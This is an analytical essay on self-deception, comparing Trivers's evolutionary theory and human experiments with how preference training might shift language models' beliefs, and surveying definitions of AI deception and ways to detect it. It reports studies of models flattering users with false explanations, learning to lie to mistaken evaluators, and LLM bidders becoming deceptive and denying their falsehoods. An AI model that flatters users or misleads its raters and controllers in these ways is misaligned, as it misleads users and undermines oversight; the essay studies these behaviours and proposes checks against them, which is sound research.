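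But models also give the favoured answer when they have a poor argument for it or none. Duszenko classified one model's sycophantic anchors. In about 48% of them, the model gave a false explanation or misapplied a real scientific concept. In most of the rest, it treated the user's suggestion as settled, gave in while still expressing doubt, or admitted that the answer fitted badly and chose it anyway. Islam and colleagues likewise found that a flat statement of the wrong answer, which gives a model nothing to build a case from, worked better than an appeal to authority. The average success rates were 58% and 45% when the pressure came with the question.

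One explanation is that Kunda's condition applies to belief, and a model can write a conclusion without believing it. If so, the condition should hold when training changes beliefs. Consistent with this, training on synthetic documents planted plausible falsehoods more easily than implausible ones. Howe and Carroll's questions could test whether the condition also applies to choices, because the gap between the immediate and delayed rewards varies. If the trained model needs a plausible case for taking the immediate reward, it should take it when waiting would gain little but not when waiting would gain a great deal.

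Some of this research calls models "motivated" without showing that they want a particular conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response "motivated" if the model gives the hinted answer when it sees the hint and a different answer when it doesn't. A student who changes her answer because she trusts an expert would meet that definition, even if she had no preference about which answer was right.

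Sycophancy doesn't require a wish for approval either. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent commercial models factual questions along with a user's false belief, and told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The false belief shifted the answers about as much in both cases, whereas a person who agrees in order to please should agree less when the user won't see the answer. Models also followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that the models give the user's claim too much weight as information. Training on approval could still have taught them to do this, because a habit learned from rewards can persist when there is nobody to please.

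Howe and Carroll's experiment better supports the comparison with human self-deception. It rewarded models for opposite choices on the same questions, which resembles randomly assigning people different motives, and the models produced opposite arguments. But the students who had used an answer key kept their inflated view of themselves when they faced a new test, and lost money because of it. Howe and Carroll's models have not yet had a similar test, which would check whether a claim from their reasoning affects what they do on a task that gives them no reason to defend the claim.

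## Did self-deception evolve because it helps people deceive others?

People who hold false beliefs will sometimes act on them and be harmed. Natural selection should therefore have worked against self-deception unless it also brings a benefit. Robert Trivers proposed that it helps people deceive others, because they are more convincing when they believe their own falsehoods. Experiments give fairly good evidence that people who need to persuade others shift their own beliefs first, and weaker evidence that the shift makes them more persuasive. It is much harder to show that self-deception evolved for this reason.

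### Trivers's argument

Trivers published the idea in 1976, in his foreword to *The Selfish Gene* by the biologist Richard Dawkins. If animals often gain by deceiving each other, those that can spot deception will do better. Deceivers then need to hide the signs that give them away, and a deceiver who doesn't know he is deceiving anyone has nothing to hide. Trivers concluded that natural selection doesn't always favour minds with more accurate pictures of the world. In Cook's interview with him, *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, he says he became fascinated in the 1970s by what anyone could gain from lying to themselves, and his answer starts from the fact that deception works only when nobody detects it.

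Suppose a man selling a car suspects that its engine is failing, but tells a buyer that it is in good condition. In *Deceit and Self-Deception* (2010), Trivers lists three cues that could give him away to a stranger: nervousness, visible attempts to control himself, and signs of mental strain. Trivers considers mental strain the most important. The seller has to keep the truth in mind, avoid mentioning it, and make everything else he says fit the lie.

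If a seller first convinces himself that an engine's knocking is harmless, he can simply say what he thinks. Trivers developed this idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They claim that self-deception removes the cues to conscious deception and spares the deceiver the mental effort of lying. It can also reduce the punishment. If the engine fails a week later, the seller can honestly say that he didn't know, and the buyer may treat him as a fool instead of a cheat. Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception can help people even when no particular lie is involved, because people who overrate themselves can display more confidence than they have earned, and others often reward confidence.

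In 2010, Trivers defined self-deception as hiding true information in the unconscious mind. The 2011 theory also uses divisions within the mind, such as that between conscious and unconscious memories, to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. But as Schwardmann and van der Weele read it, the theory also covers people who never take in the unwelcome facts. The two cases may have different drawbacks. A seller who unconsciously knows the engine is faulty might still avoid long journeys in the car. If he instead turned up the radio whenever the engine knocked, he has no such protection, but he also has no hidden knowledge that he could accidentally reveal to a buyer.

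### When self-deception would pay

A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. The seller gains G if the buyer believes him and loses P if the buyer catches him. A buyer catches a knowing liar with probability k and a sincere but mistaken seller with probability s. Acting on the false belief costs the seller C on average, for example because he puts off a repair. The expected payoffs are:

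lying knowingly: (1 − k)G − kP

self-deception: (1 − s)G − sP − C

Self-deception has the higher payoff when

(k − s)(G + P) > C

The table uses G = 10 and P = 20.

| Situation | k | s | Lying knowingly | Self-deception | Self-deception beats lying if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers often notice lies | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 7 − C | C is below 6 |
| Buyers rarely notice lies | 0.14 | 0.10 | 5.8 | 7 − C | C is below 1.2 |
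| The facts often come out anyway | 0.40 | 0.30 | −2 | 1 − C | C is below 3 |

The difference between k and s matters more than how often buyers catch liars. In the third situation buyers catch more knowing liars than in the first, but they also catch more sincere sellers, so sincerity gives less protection.

The formula compares lying with self-deception and leaves out honesty. If telling the truth has a payoff of zero, a seller in the third situation with C = 2 does better by deceiving himself (−1) than by lying (−2), but he does best by admitting that the engine knocks.

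It also omits two of the benefits that von Hippel and Trivers claim. Suppose knowing lies cost an amount M in mental effort, and a sincere seller who is caught faces a smaller penalty, P′. Self-deception then pays if

C < (k − s)(G + P) + s(P − P′) + M

With P′ = 10 and s = 0.10, the lighter punishment raises the limit on C by 1. That is a small increase when buyers often notice lies, but it nearly doubles the limit, from 1.2 to 2.2, when they rarely do.

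C can be very large. Trivers argues that the pilot of an Air Florida plane that crashed outside Washington, DC, had repeatedly played down the danger and explained away warnings. If self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, the benefits must have outweighed such losses on average over many generations. Nobody can measure G, P and C for those generations, so researchers have instead tested whether a reason to persuade changes what people believe today, and whether believing a claim makes them more persuasive.

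### Do people persuade themselves first?

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid participants to write persuasive essays presenting a man as likeable or unlikeable, and let them watch videos of his behaviour for as long as they liked. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that participants stopped watching early when the first videos suited their task, and that their own opinions shifted toward the side they had to argue.

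Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment measured how much more confident people became when they expected a chance to earn money by persuading others. The 288 participants competed in anonymous groups of four and could earn €15 by convincing an "employer", in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had scored in their group's top two. Before any meeting, everyone privately stated the probability that they had scored that well, and accurate answers were rewarded with money. Those who knew about the meetings gave an average of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. The correct average was 50%, since half of each group is in the top two. The prospect of persuading someone therefore accounts for about a third of the overconfidence among those who knew about the meetings.

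That difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group, who gave a probability of 5%. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

People may also look for flattering evidence about themselves when they have someone to persuade. Soldà (2020) let some participants gather information about their own performance before they tried to persuade others that they had done well. These participants searched in a way that tended to bring them positive feedback.

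Professional persuaders might learn to separate what they argue from what they believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four international debating competitions, with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Its accompanying statement was that more than 35% of UK citizens surveyed in 2018 saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without internal border checks. If true, this would help the side supporting the motion.

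At the start of the competition, the two sides' beliefs did not differ. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side gave more credence to facts that favored its position, and their beliefs differed by about 7 percentage points. Debaters were also about 6 points more confident that teams on their own side would win the same debate in other rooms. They knew their sides had been assigned at random, so they had no reason to treat the assignment as evidence.

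The shift was fairly hard to undo. After debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, a gap of about 5 points remained in their factual beliefs, and about 80% of it was still there the next day. Raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Judges at the same events, who had no side to argue, answered the same questions more accurately. When the prize was €50, the debaters' lower accuracy cost them an average of about €2.

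However, the shift was small, averaging 0.18 standard deviations across the three outcomes. That is about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. The third outcome, how debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion, barely changed before the debate. The gap in factual beliefs was about half as large among more experienced debaters as among the others. This is slightly surprising if self-deception helps people persuade, though experienced debaters may have learned to sound sincere without it.

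Schwardmann and colleagues mention a case with higher stakes. Financial advisers often invest their own money in the same underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. Selling the funds may have convinced the advisers that they were good investments, in which case their losses would be a real example of C. But the advisers may instead have chosen to sell funds they already believed in.

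### Does believing a claim make people more persuasive?

Confident people may persuade others because of some other trait, such as good looks or an outgoing manner. To separate confidence from such traits, Schwardmann and van der Weele varied confidence at random. After contestants had stated their beliefs, a computer showed each of them a black or red ball. The ball had a 75% chance of being black for those in the top two and a 25% chance for everyone else. Black was therefore good news, but contestants who had done equally well could see different colours by chance and end up with different levels of confidence.

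Each contestant then met four employers one at a time and told each, in one sentence, the chance that he or she had scored in the top two. Employers earned money for judging correctly. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. The effect fell only to 0.29 when the researchers controlled for the stated chance, so most of it seems to have come from how contestants looked or sounded, as Trivers would expect. However, the estimates are imprecise, and Schwardmann and van der Weele treat the stated chance and the manner of delivery as about equally important.

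The ball could also have influenced employers by changing the person's mood. Someone who has just had good news may smile more, and the smile might win over an employer even if the belief made no difference.

The practical benefit in this experiment was probably small. Learning about the meetings raised contestants' confidence by about 4 points, which would raise an employer's estimate by little more than 1 point (0.32 points for each point of confidence). In the follow-up, some contestants learned about the meetings before stating their beliefs and others only afterwards. The first group did no better with employers, but the second group's confidence had almost caught up by then, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether self-deception helps.

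The debating competitions offer another test. Some debaters already agreed with their side before they knew they would argue it. They scored slightly higher, but chance could easily explain the difference. Talking oneself into a belief also might not help as much as having held it all along.

In experiments by Smith, Trivers and von Hippel and by Soldà, people whose beliefs had shifted were also more persuasive in writing. A reader can't see a writer fidget or hear his voice shake, so the benefit can't have come from hiding nervousness. Believing the claim may have spared the writers the mental effort of lying, or it may have helped them write a better case. The second explanation would still make self-deception useful for persuasion, but it has little to do with avoiding detection.

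### Are people good enough at spotting lies?

Trivers's argument works only if listeners can tell a knowing liar from a sincere speaker. Researchers including Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who reviewed research on judgments of deception in 2006, have found that people do this poorly. Schwardmann and van der Weele write that people in laboratory studies generally do somewhat better than chance.

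The payoff formula shows how serious this objection is. Suppose half the statements a buyer hears are lies, and the buyer suspects a self-deceived seller exactly as often as an honest one. The buyer correctly identifies a share k of the lies and 1 − s of the sincere statements, so

accuracy = (k + 1 − s) / 2

which means that k − s = 2 × accuracy − 1. A buyer who is right 60% of the time gives k − s = 0.20, as in the first row of the table, and self-deception pays if C is below 6. At 52% accuracy, k − s is only 0.04 and the limit falls to 1.2. Guessing gives a difference of zero, and then hiding the cues has no value at all.

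One reply is that laboratory studies underestimate how well people spot lies in ordinary life. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that people also try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers, who have more experience, training or information than strangers in an experiment. For most of human evolution, people lived in small groups where listeners knew the speaker well and a reputation for lying could last a lifetime. That would have made both k and P larger.

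But people who know each other often catch lies by learning the facts. A wife who finds a hotel receipt has caught her husband whether or not he believes his own story. Such evidence raises k and s together, as in the third row of the table, so it does little to favour self-deception unless she would punish a sincere husband less.

In a third of their sessions, Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to improve detection by giving employers a three-minute tutorial that told them to watch for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and facial expressions that didn't match the words. If confidence helps by hiding such signs, it should have helped more with these employers, but there was no sign that it did. However, only seven of the 48 contestants in these sessions had drawn a misleading ball, which left almost no random variation in confidence to study. The researchers regard the question as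 open.

Another reply treats detection and concealment as an arms race. Some commentators on the 2011 article argued that self-deception should respond to the risk of detection, which depends on factors such as the listener's status and the number of people listening. On this view, listeners may detect lies poorly today because deceivers have become so good at hiding the signs. But the lies in most laboratory studies are deliberate. If people can already tell deliberate lies without giving themselves away, self-deception would help them less.

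The objection is weaker against the other benefits. Lying takes mental effort even if no listener notices it, and lighter punishment matters most when the facts come out. Confidence can also persuade a listener who isn't looking for lies. Listeners could discount that confidence if they knew that persuaders tend to convince themselves. Judges at the online debating competitions predicted a gap of about 10 points between the two sides' factual beliefs, and the actual gap was about 8. But the researchers had asked them for this prediction, so it doesn't show that listeners usually make such an allowance.

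### Comfort and motivation

Psychologists and economists have more often explained self-deception by what it does for the self-deceiver. Believing in one's own ability may feel good, reduce anxiety about the future, or motivate a person to finish something difficult. This explanation seems to fit Dr Androvna, the cancer specialist who insists that she isn't ill, because she has more reason to want comfort than to persuade anyone.

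Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that it is unclear why selection would preserve a desire for pleasant but harmful beliefs. Feeling better doesn't by itself help anyone survive or reproduce. This reply is less convincing against the idea that self-deception evolved because it motivates people. A hunter who overestimates his chances may keep going after a more realistic one has given up, and sometimes he will catch something.

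Self-deception without an audience doesn't refute Trivers either. The capacity for it could have evolved because it helped people persuade each other, and people might then use it for comfort as well. The experimenters similarly point out that the theory doesn't require people to deceive themselves only when they have someone else to deceive. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any example of private self-deception is compatible with it.

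The follow-up experiment tested why people's confidence shifted. The shift was larger among people who thought that confidence helps in the meetings, but the difference was only marginally significant. The shift was no larger among people who especially disliked lying, as might be expected if they were trying to avoid guilt. There was also no clear sign that people raised their confidence so they could look forward to success or appear consistent to the experimenter. These results modestly favour persuasion over the alternatives. With a few hundred participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect of comfort or guilt.

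The shift was also smaller in assertive people, who were more confident to begin with. Their overconfidence seems to be a stable trait that doesn't depend on having an audience, and this experiment can't show where it came from.

### Could it be a by-product of arguing?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a different evolutionary account, which he developed with Dan Sperber. They argue that human reasoning evolved to persuade others, so people are good at finding arguments for their own side. A person who collects reasons for one conclusion may then come to believe it. On this account, selection favoured the one-sided search for reasons, and the change in the person's own belief is a side effect.

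The debaters' preparation provides some evidence for this. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence about which side would win. One-sided preparation may explain more than that, because the researchers counted arguments and noted which ones the debaters thought very strong, and a count can miss much of what makes a case persuasive. Even so, Schwardmann and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish Mercier and Sperber's account from Trivers's.

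In *Living a Lie*, Mercier also doubts that overconfidence helps people in the long run. An applicant who oversells himself may get the job and then fail at it, and people who see this will trust him less next time. In the payoff formula, this loss of trust would lower the payoff of self-deception. But people who lie knowingly face the same risk, so this objection counts more strongly against deception in general than against self-deception in particular.

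Mercier also objects to the term "self-deception", because there may be no part of the mind that tries to fool another. Others would reserve the word for people who hold two contradictory beliefs, which neither the contestants nor the debaters have been shown to do. Schwardmann and van der Weele answer that they use it as a metaphor for a change in belief caused by the advantages of holding the new belief. Trivers's evolutionary argument can still hold with this meaning, because a buyer responds to the seller's sincerity, however the seller arrived at it.

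Researchers could test Trivers's account against the by-product account by asking two groups of debaters to prepare the same case for the same length of time. One group would expect to present it in person to people trained to detect lies, and the other would expect someone else to read it out. If one-sided preparation is the whole explanation, both groups should come to believe the case equally. If self-deception responds to the risk of detection, the group that expects to present in person should believe it more.

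A stronger shift in belief among people who thought confidence helps would support the idea that self-deception serves persuasion, but people could have learned to deceive themselves within their own lifetimes. A child who finds that adults accept her excuses more readily when she half believes them could acquire the habit without inheriting a tendency toward it. To show that the habit evolved, researchers would need other evidence, such as finding it in children too young to have learned that sincerity persuades, and in societies that detect and punish lies in very different ways.

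## Does the evolutionary argument apply to models in training?

Preference training, like natural selection, can strengthen a trait that succeeds even if it makes beliefs less accurate. But Trivers's argument also depends on listeners catching people who knowingly lie more often than people who believe the false things they say. Raters who see only text may be unable to do this, so the argument gives less reason to expect belief shift in models than self-deception in people.

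### From survival to reward

The man selling a car was better off deceiving himself than lying if (k − s)(G + P) was greater than C. Each term has a counterpart in the training of the business-plan assistant.

| Term | Selling a car | Training the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| G | The seller's gain if the buyer believes him | The reward if the rater accepts the praise |
| P | His loss if the buyer catches him | The reward lost if the rater rejects the praise |
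| k | The chance that the buyer catches a knowing lie | The chance that the rater rejects praise the assistant disbelieves |
| s | The chance that the buyer catches a sincere falsehood | The chance that the rater rejects praise the assistant believes |
| C | The cost of acting on the false belief | The reward lost on other tasks because of the false belief |

The longer version of the inequality included two more benefits of sincerity, but neither applies well to models in training. Buyers may punish a sincere seller less, but if a rater can't tell whether the assistant believes its praise, the rater will mark it down equally either way. Sincerity also spares a person the mental effort of lying, but a language model does roughly the same amount of computation per token whether what it says is true or false.

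Lying may still leave a trace inside a model. In *Rift* (2026), two models played a bluffing game in which they had to invent their own lies. Every lie produced a higher "residual rank", a measure of the model's internal activity, than its truthful counterpart. The rank rose further when the models were told to hide the lie, which would fit with hiding it taking extra internal work. But the instructions to hide it were also longer, and length alone can raise the rank. Raters don't see this activity, so it affects the reward only if it makes the reply worse.

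C includes only the tasks that the training covers. If training never includes forecasting for a bank, the assistant loses no reward when a false belief about shops makes its forecasts wrong, however much money the bank later loses. An animal bears the consequences of a false belief wherever it acts on it.

Training also works differently from natural selection. Natural selection acts on differences between individuals, so if self-deceived sellers do better than liars, they leave more descendants. Preference training repeatedly adjusts one model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. It doesn't produce both a lying assistant and a self-deceived one and then keep whichever scores higher. Even if belief shift would score highest, training might produce an override instead because that requires a smaller change.

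Conversely, an adjustment that makes praise more likely could change what the assistant believes about shops even if the belief brought no extra reward. The change in belief would be a by-product, much like the change in a debater's beliefs in Mercier and Sperber's account. So even if Trivers's argument fails for models, training could still change their beliefs.

The comparison with evolution fits better when a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one users like best, because whole models then compete. But users still judge a model mostly by its text, so this selection doesn't by itself favour the version that believes what it says.

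### Why raters may not favour belief

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on competition between AI systems, lists a higher voice, vague wording and fidgeting with objects as signs that a person is lying. Of these, only vague wording can appear in a chatbot's text. If the assistant writes the same praise whether or not it believes the praise, k equals s and the left side of the inequality is zero. Belief shift is then the worse option if it has any disadvantage.

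Believing a claim could still help the assistant argue for it better, as it seems to help people who write persuasive essays. But models may not need this help, since the ones Asad and colleagues tested could defend many false answers without rating them as likely to be true.

Some raters also share the owner's mistake. They accept the praise whether or not the assistant believes it, so both k and s are close to zero, and the accurate reply is the most likely to lose marks. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* reports that models trained by an evaluator who made systematic mistakes learned to lie. It defines lying as a gap between stated and actual beliefs, so the mistaken ratings in that experiment made what the models said differ from what they believed.

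Belief shift also has to compete with indifference. An indifferent assistant has no unwelcome conclusion to hide when it praises the plan, and it keeps its accurate knowledge for other tasks. If i is the chance that a rater rejects its praise, belief shift earns more than indifference only when

(i − s)(G + P) > C

The table uses invented numbers, with G and P both set at 1.

| What the rater can notice | k | i | s | Belief beats knowing falsehood if | Belief beats indifference if |
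|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on belief | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Never, if C is above 0 | Never, if C is above 0 |
| Hedges in one reply | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | C is below 0.20 | C is below 0.04 |
| Contradictions between replies | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | C is below 0.20 | C is below 0.40 |

When a rater reads one reply at a time, an assistant that believes what it says has little or no advantage over one that doesn't care whether it's true. The advantage grows when the rater compares replies, because an indifferent assistant may praise the shop in one reply and correctly calculate its losses in the next. An assistant that lies knowingly could try to avoid such contradictions.

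### What could make belief pay

Suppose the owner asks for an opinion of the plan, then for a monthly budget. The assistant praises the plan, but its budget shows the shop running out of money in May. A rater who reads the whole conversation may reject both replies. If the assistant believed the shop would attract far more customers than the plan predicts, its budget would be consistent with its praise.

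Training could also remove the contradiction without changing the belief, by teaching the assistant to repeat its verdict throughout the conversation. This is harder to learn when the questions are more varied. An assistant that must write budgets, staffing plans and answers to a landlord might find it easier to keep them all consistent with its praise if it represented the shop as sound.

Hedges are a weaker reason to expect belief shift. In *Machine Bullshit*, misleading hedges became more common after training, so the reward used there can't have punished them much. A model can also learn to leave out "may" and "might" without becoming more confident. Still, *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for AI statements, warns that rewarding both honesty and falsehoods could encourage a system to believe the falsehoods. Penalising signs that a model doesn't believe what it says could therefore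 reward belief shift.

A false belief can do almost no harm to an assistant's other work. If a user asks for an opinion of a poem, almost nothing else the assistant does depends on whether that poem is good. The harm is greater if training changes the standard by which the assistant judges all amateur poems, because it would then edit them badly and choose the wrong winners in a competition. But it loses reward for these mistakes only if its training includes editing or judging tasks whose raters have better taste.

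### Researchers who make the comparison

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* applies Trivers's argument directly to AI. It argues that even if people could reliably read an AI's beliefs and make sure that it reported them honestly, the AI could still mislead its controllers if it sincerely believed that a dangerous plan was safe. The paper concludes that competition could produce systems that seem more benevolent than they are, "believing their own illusion, just as humans do".

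The paper is right that honesty would not be enough in this situation, but it doesn't show that competition would produce such beliefs, and it offers no experiment on the question. Its human evidence includes a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. This shows overconfidence, but not that the overconfidence evolved to deceive anyone. The paper's scenario also differs from ordinary preference training, where raters read only text. Controllers who can read beliefs would catch a statement the model knows is false even if the text looked perfect, so k − s would be much larger for them than for those raters.

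In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) report what they call self-deception in models that competed for contracts. Two models at a time made bids, each with a private description of its abilities. A third model, which never saw these descriptions, chose the winner. After a session, the bidders reviewed it and rewrote their own instructions. An auditing model that could see the private descriptions recorded the bidders' false claims.

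When the bidders reflected without guidance, they generally became more deceptive, and many chose deception explicitly. They still recognised all of their falsehoods afterwards. Other bidders received guidance that encouraged them to mislead, and some failed to acknowledge about 30% of their falsehoods. They never labelled an honest statement as deceptive.

This is weak evidence of self-deception. A bidder encouraged to mislead may also mislead when asked whether it has lied, or it may have come to see exaggeration as normal salesmanship. The bidders' weights never changed, so the denials can't show a belief shift from training. The unguided bidders are more relevant to Trivers's argument, since competition made them more deceptive without making them lose track of the truth. But that result covers only one round of revision, which is too short to test whether sincere bidders would eventually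 do better.

### Which claims are most at risk?

The inequality suggests that belief shift is most likely where a false belief does little harm elsewhere and raters repeatedly reward the same conclusion. In the earlier experiments, claims were also easier to plant when the model was already uncertain about them. These points lead to the following predictions, which nobody has yet tested for preference training.

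| Claim | Other tasks that depend on it | How often raters could check it | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your poem is moving" | Very few | Hardly ever | High |
| "This shop will probably last two years" | Few | Only after two years | High |
| "I tell users when I disagree with them" | Few | Rarely | High |
| A false official account of a censored event | Questions about its causes and consequences | Rarely, where the censorship applies | Medium |
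| "A shop can survive on sales below its rent" | Accounts, loans and exam questions | Often | Low |
| "18 − 12 = 5" | Almost any task with numbers | Immediately | Very low |

Vague and evaluative claims are at risk of belief shift because they imply few definite predictions. An assistant that wrongly believes a shop has "real potential" will make few other errors as a result. However, a rater may find it hard to tell knowing praise from sincere praise on such subjects, which reduces k − s. The case for expecting a shift therefore rests more on the small number of errors and the weak initial belief than on the benefit Trivers described, and the shift might well be a by-product.

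Training may be most likely to give a model false beliefs about itself. A developer may reward the same description of the assistant's character across thousands of conversations, whereas a particular shop appears in only one. Pretraining text contains little about a model that didn't yet exist, so little of it contradicts the description. Raters who see one conversation also can't tell whether the assistant usually disagrees with users who are wrong. False beliefs about its abilities should be less likely if the training includes using them, because an assistant that wrongly believes it can open a file will fail at the task.

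These predictions could be wrong. If preference training changed beliefs about arithmetic as readily as beliefs about poems, the loss of performance on other tasks would not be protecting beliefs in the way the inequality implies. If it changed neither, even when raters rewarded the same claim for a long time, an override would be the better explanation for both arithmetic and poems.

### Is a sincere falsehood deception?

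Suppose the business-plan assistant now believes its praise because raters rewarded it. This differs from both agreement bias, a tendency to go along with the user, and strategic deception, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines as attempting to systematically cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. If a pessimistic owner says her shop will fail, an assistant with an agreement bias agrees with her, while the assistant with the shifted belief tells her the shop is sound. It would also say this to a bank, even if it had nothing to gain from misleading the bank.

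Definitions of lying or dishonesty that require the speaker to disbelieve the statement classify the assistant's praise as an honest mistake. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model knows that it is false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls a false statement dishonest if the system "believes" it to be false, and incompetent if the system assesses it as true. "Incompetent" is an odd description of an assistant that gives exactly the answers its training rewarded. The label would also group it with an assistant that learned a mistaken rule about rents from a bad textbook.

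Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* uses a functional definition, based on the effect on users and not on belief, under which the assistant deceives the owners. But the survey also counts models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text, so the assistant with the bad textbook could be deceptive too. A 2025 survey with the same main title draws on research on animal signalling and describes the outcome of deception as benefiting the system. The rewarded praise fits this description better than the textbook mistake does, if reward during training counts as a benefit.

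A causal definition is based on why the assistant makes the claim or holds the belief. *Truthful AI* defines an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little selection for truth. The definition deliberately leaves out belief. Its test is to imagine changing either the facts or what would benefit the speaker, and to see which change would alter the statement.

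The same test works for a belief. Suppose the assistant, after training that rewards praise, gives both strong and weak shops an 80% chance of survival, while a copy trained on rewards for criticism gives both 30%. The estimate changes by 50 percentage points with the reward but doesn't change with the strength of the shop, so the reward explains the belief. With a real model, the two influences would be harder to separate, and the test would measure how much the reward explains the belief instead of giving a yes or no.

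Shkolnikov also asks about causes but reaches a different conclusion. He defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. He asks separately whether a model prefers a false answer, whether that preference depends on the advantage of misleading the listener, and where the strategy came from. The assistant does prefer to give false praise. But it gives the same praise when it has nothing to gain from misleading the listener, and the habit came from the raters' rewards, not from a plan of its own, so it would not be deceitful by his definition.

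The two causal accounts conflict because they concern different moments. *Truthful AI* counts selection during training, while Shkolnikov looks for a reason to mislead at the time of the reply. The table compares four versions of the assistant discussing the same weak shop.

| Assistant | What a pessimistic owner hears | What the bank hears | If lying requires disbelief | Functional definition | *Truthful AI*'s causal definition |
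|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | The shop is weak | The shop is weak | Disputed when it flatters | Deception | A lie if the bias is strong |
| Strategic deception | Whatever serves its aim | Whatever serves its aim | A lie | Deception | A lie |
| Belief shifted by reward | The shop is sound | The shop is sound | An honest mistake | Deception | A lie if the reward's effect is strong |
| Belief from a bad textbook | The shop is sound | The shop is sound | An honest mistake | Deception if systematic | Not a lie |

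Smith and colleagues, in their paper on deception detectors, use a comparison with animals that helps to classify the shifted belief. A stick insect deceives birds passively, because its body looks like a twig whether or not a bird is watching. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play shows conditioned deception, which depends on a cue. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically, because he expects to change what his opponent thinks.

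Simple flattery resembles the dog's whining, which a hopeful owner sets off. The shifted belief is closer to the stick insect's camouflage, because earlier selection produced it and the assistant doesn't switch it on for a particular listener. "Sincere but reward-selected falsehood" describes it more accurately than "lie" or "mistake" alone, because the phrase identifies the reward as what a developer has to change and doesn't imply that the assistant is hiding what it knows.

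A developer may be responsible for false claims that its model makes sincerely. *Truthful AI* describes a spokesperson who sincerely repeats a claim that others at her company know is false, and notes that we might say the company lied. Similarly, if an assistant's developer knows that the raters reward unfounded praise but sells the assistant as a business adviser anyway, the assistant's sincerity does little to excuse the developer.

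### Checks that don't depend on a mismatch

Once the assistant believes the praise it gives, a lie detector cannot flag that praise as a lie. Developers can still compare the assistant with a copy they saved before preference training, by applying several measures of belief to the same claims. They also need a control copy, because training can change beliefs for reasons unrelated to flattery.

Suppose they ask about 200 new shops with weak plans. The original copy gives the shops an average survival chance of 20%, and the assistant trained on rewards for praise gives them 50%. A control copy, trained on the same plans with rewards that don't depend on praise, gives them 25%. The reward for praise accounts for about 25 points of the 30-point rise. The bank should request these forecasts, so that the assistant has no shop owner to please.

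Comparing the copies can't show whether training made the assistant's beliefs better or worse, so the developers then have to find out how many of the 200 shops survive. If 40 do, the original forecast was right and the reward for praise made the assistant's beliefs worse. If about 100 do, the raters knew something the original copy didn't, and the assistant learned it from them.

Each check covers some of the other's gaps. If the earlier copy had already learned a flattering falsehood from its pretraining text, a before-and-after comparison would show no change, but checking against outcomes would reveal the error. For claims with no settled answer yet, the comparison can at least identify which beliefs moved in the direction the reward favoured. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for commercial models because they don't have the earlier copy.

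Comparing internal activity is harder than comparing forecasts because training can rotate the truth direction, though ordinary training sometimes rotates it only slightly. Du and colleagues found that the truth direction from an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model could flip true-or-false answers in later versions of the model about as well as those versions' own directions could. A comparison is therefore feasible for some models, but researchers would have to repeat this check after training that strongly rewards a particular falsehood.

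Claims about the model itself need a different comparison. "I tell users when I disagree with them" may be false of the original copy and true of the trained one, so a change in belief could be correct. The developers should instead compare how often each copy disagrees with users who are wrong with how often it says it does. For poems, they could compare the assistant's ratings with those of readers who don't know who wrote them. This would show whether the assistant rates poems more highly than people with no reason to please the poet, though it wouldn't settle whether the poems are good.

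Checking statements against facts also lets us set a standard without deciding what the assistant believes. *Truthful AI* proposes penalising "negligent" falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The rent exceeds the expected sales in the plan's own figures, so calling the shop sound would fail that standard whether or not the assistant believed it.
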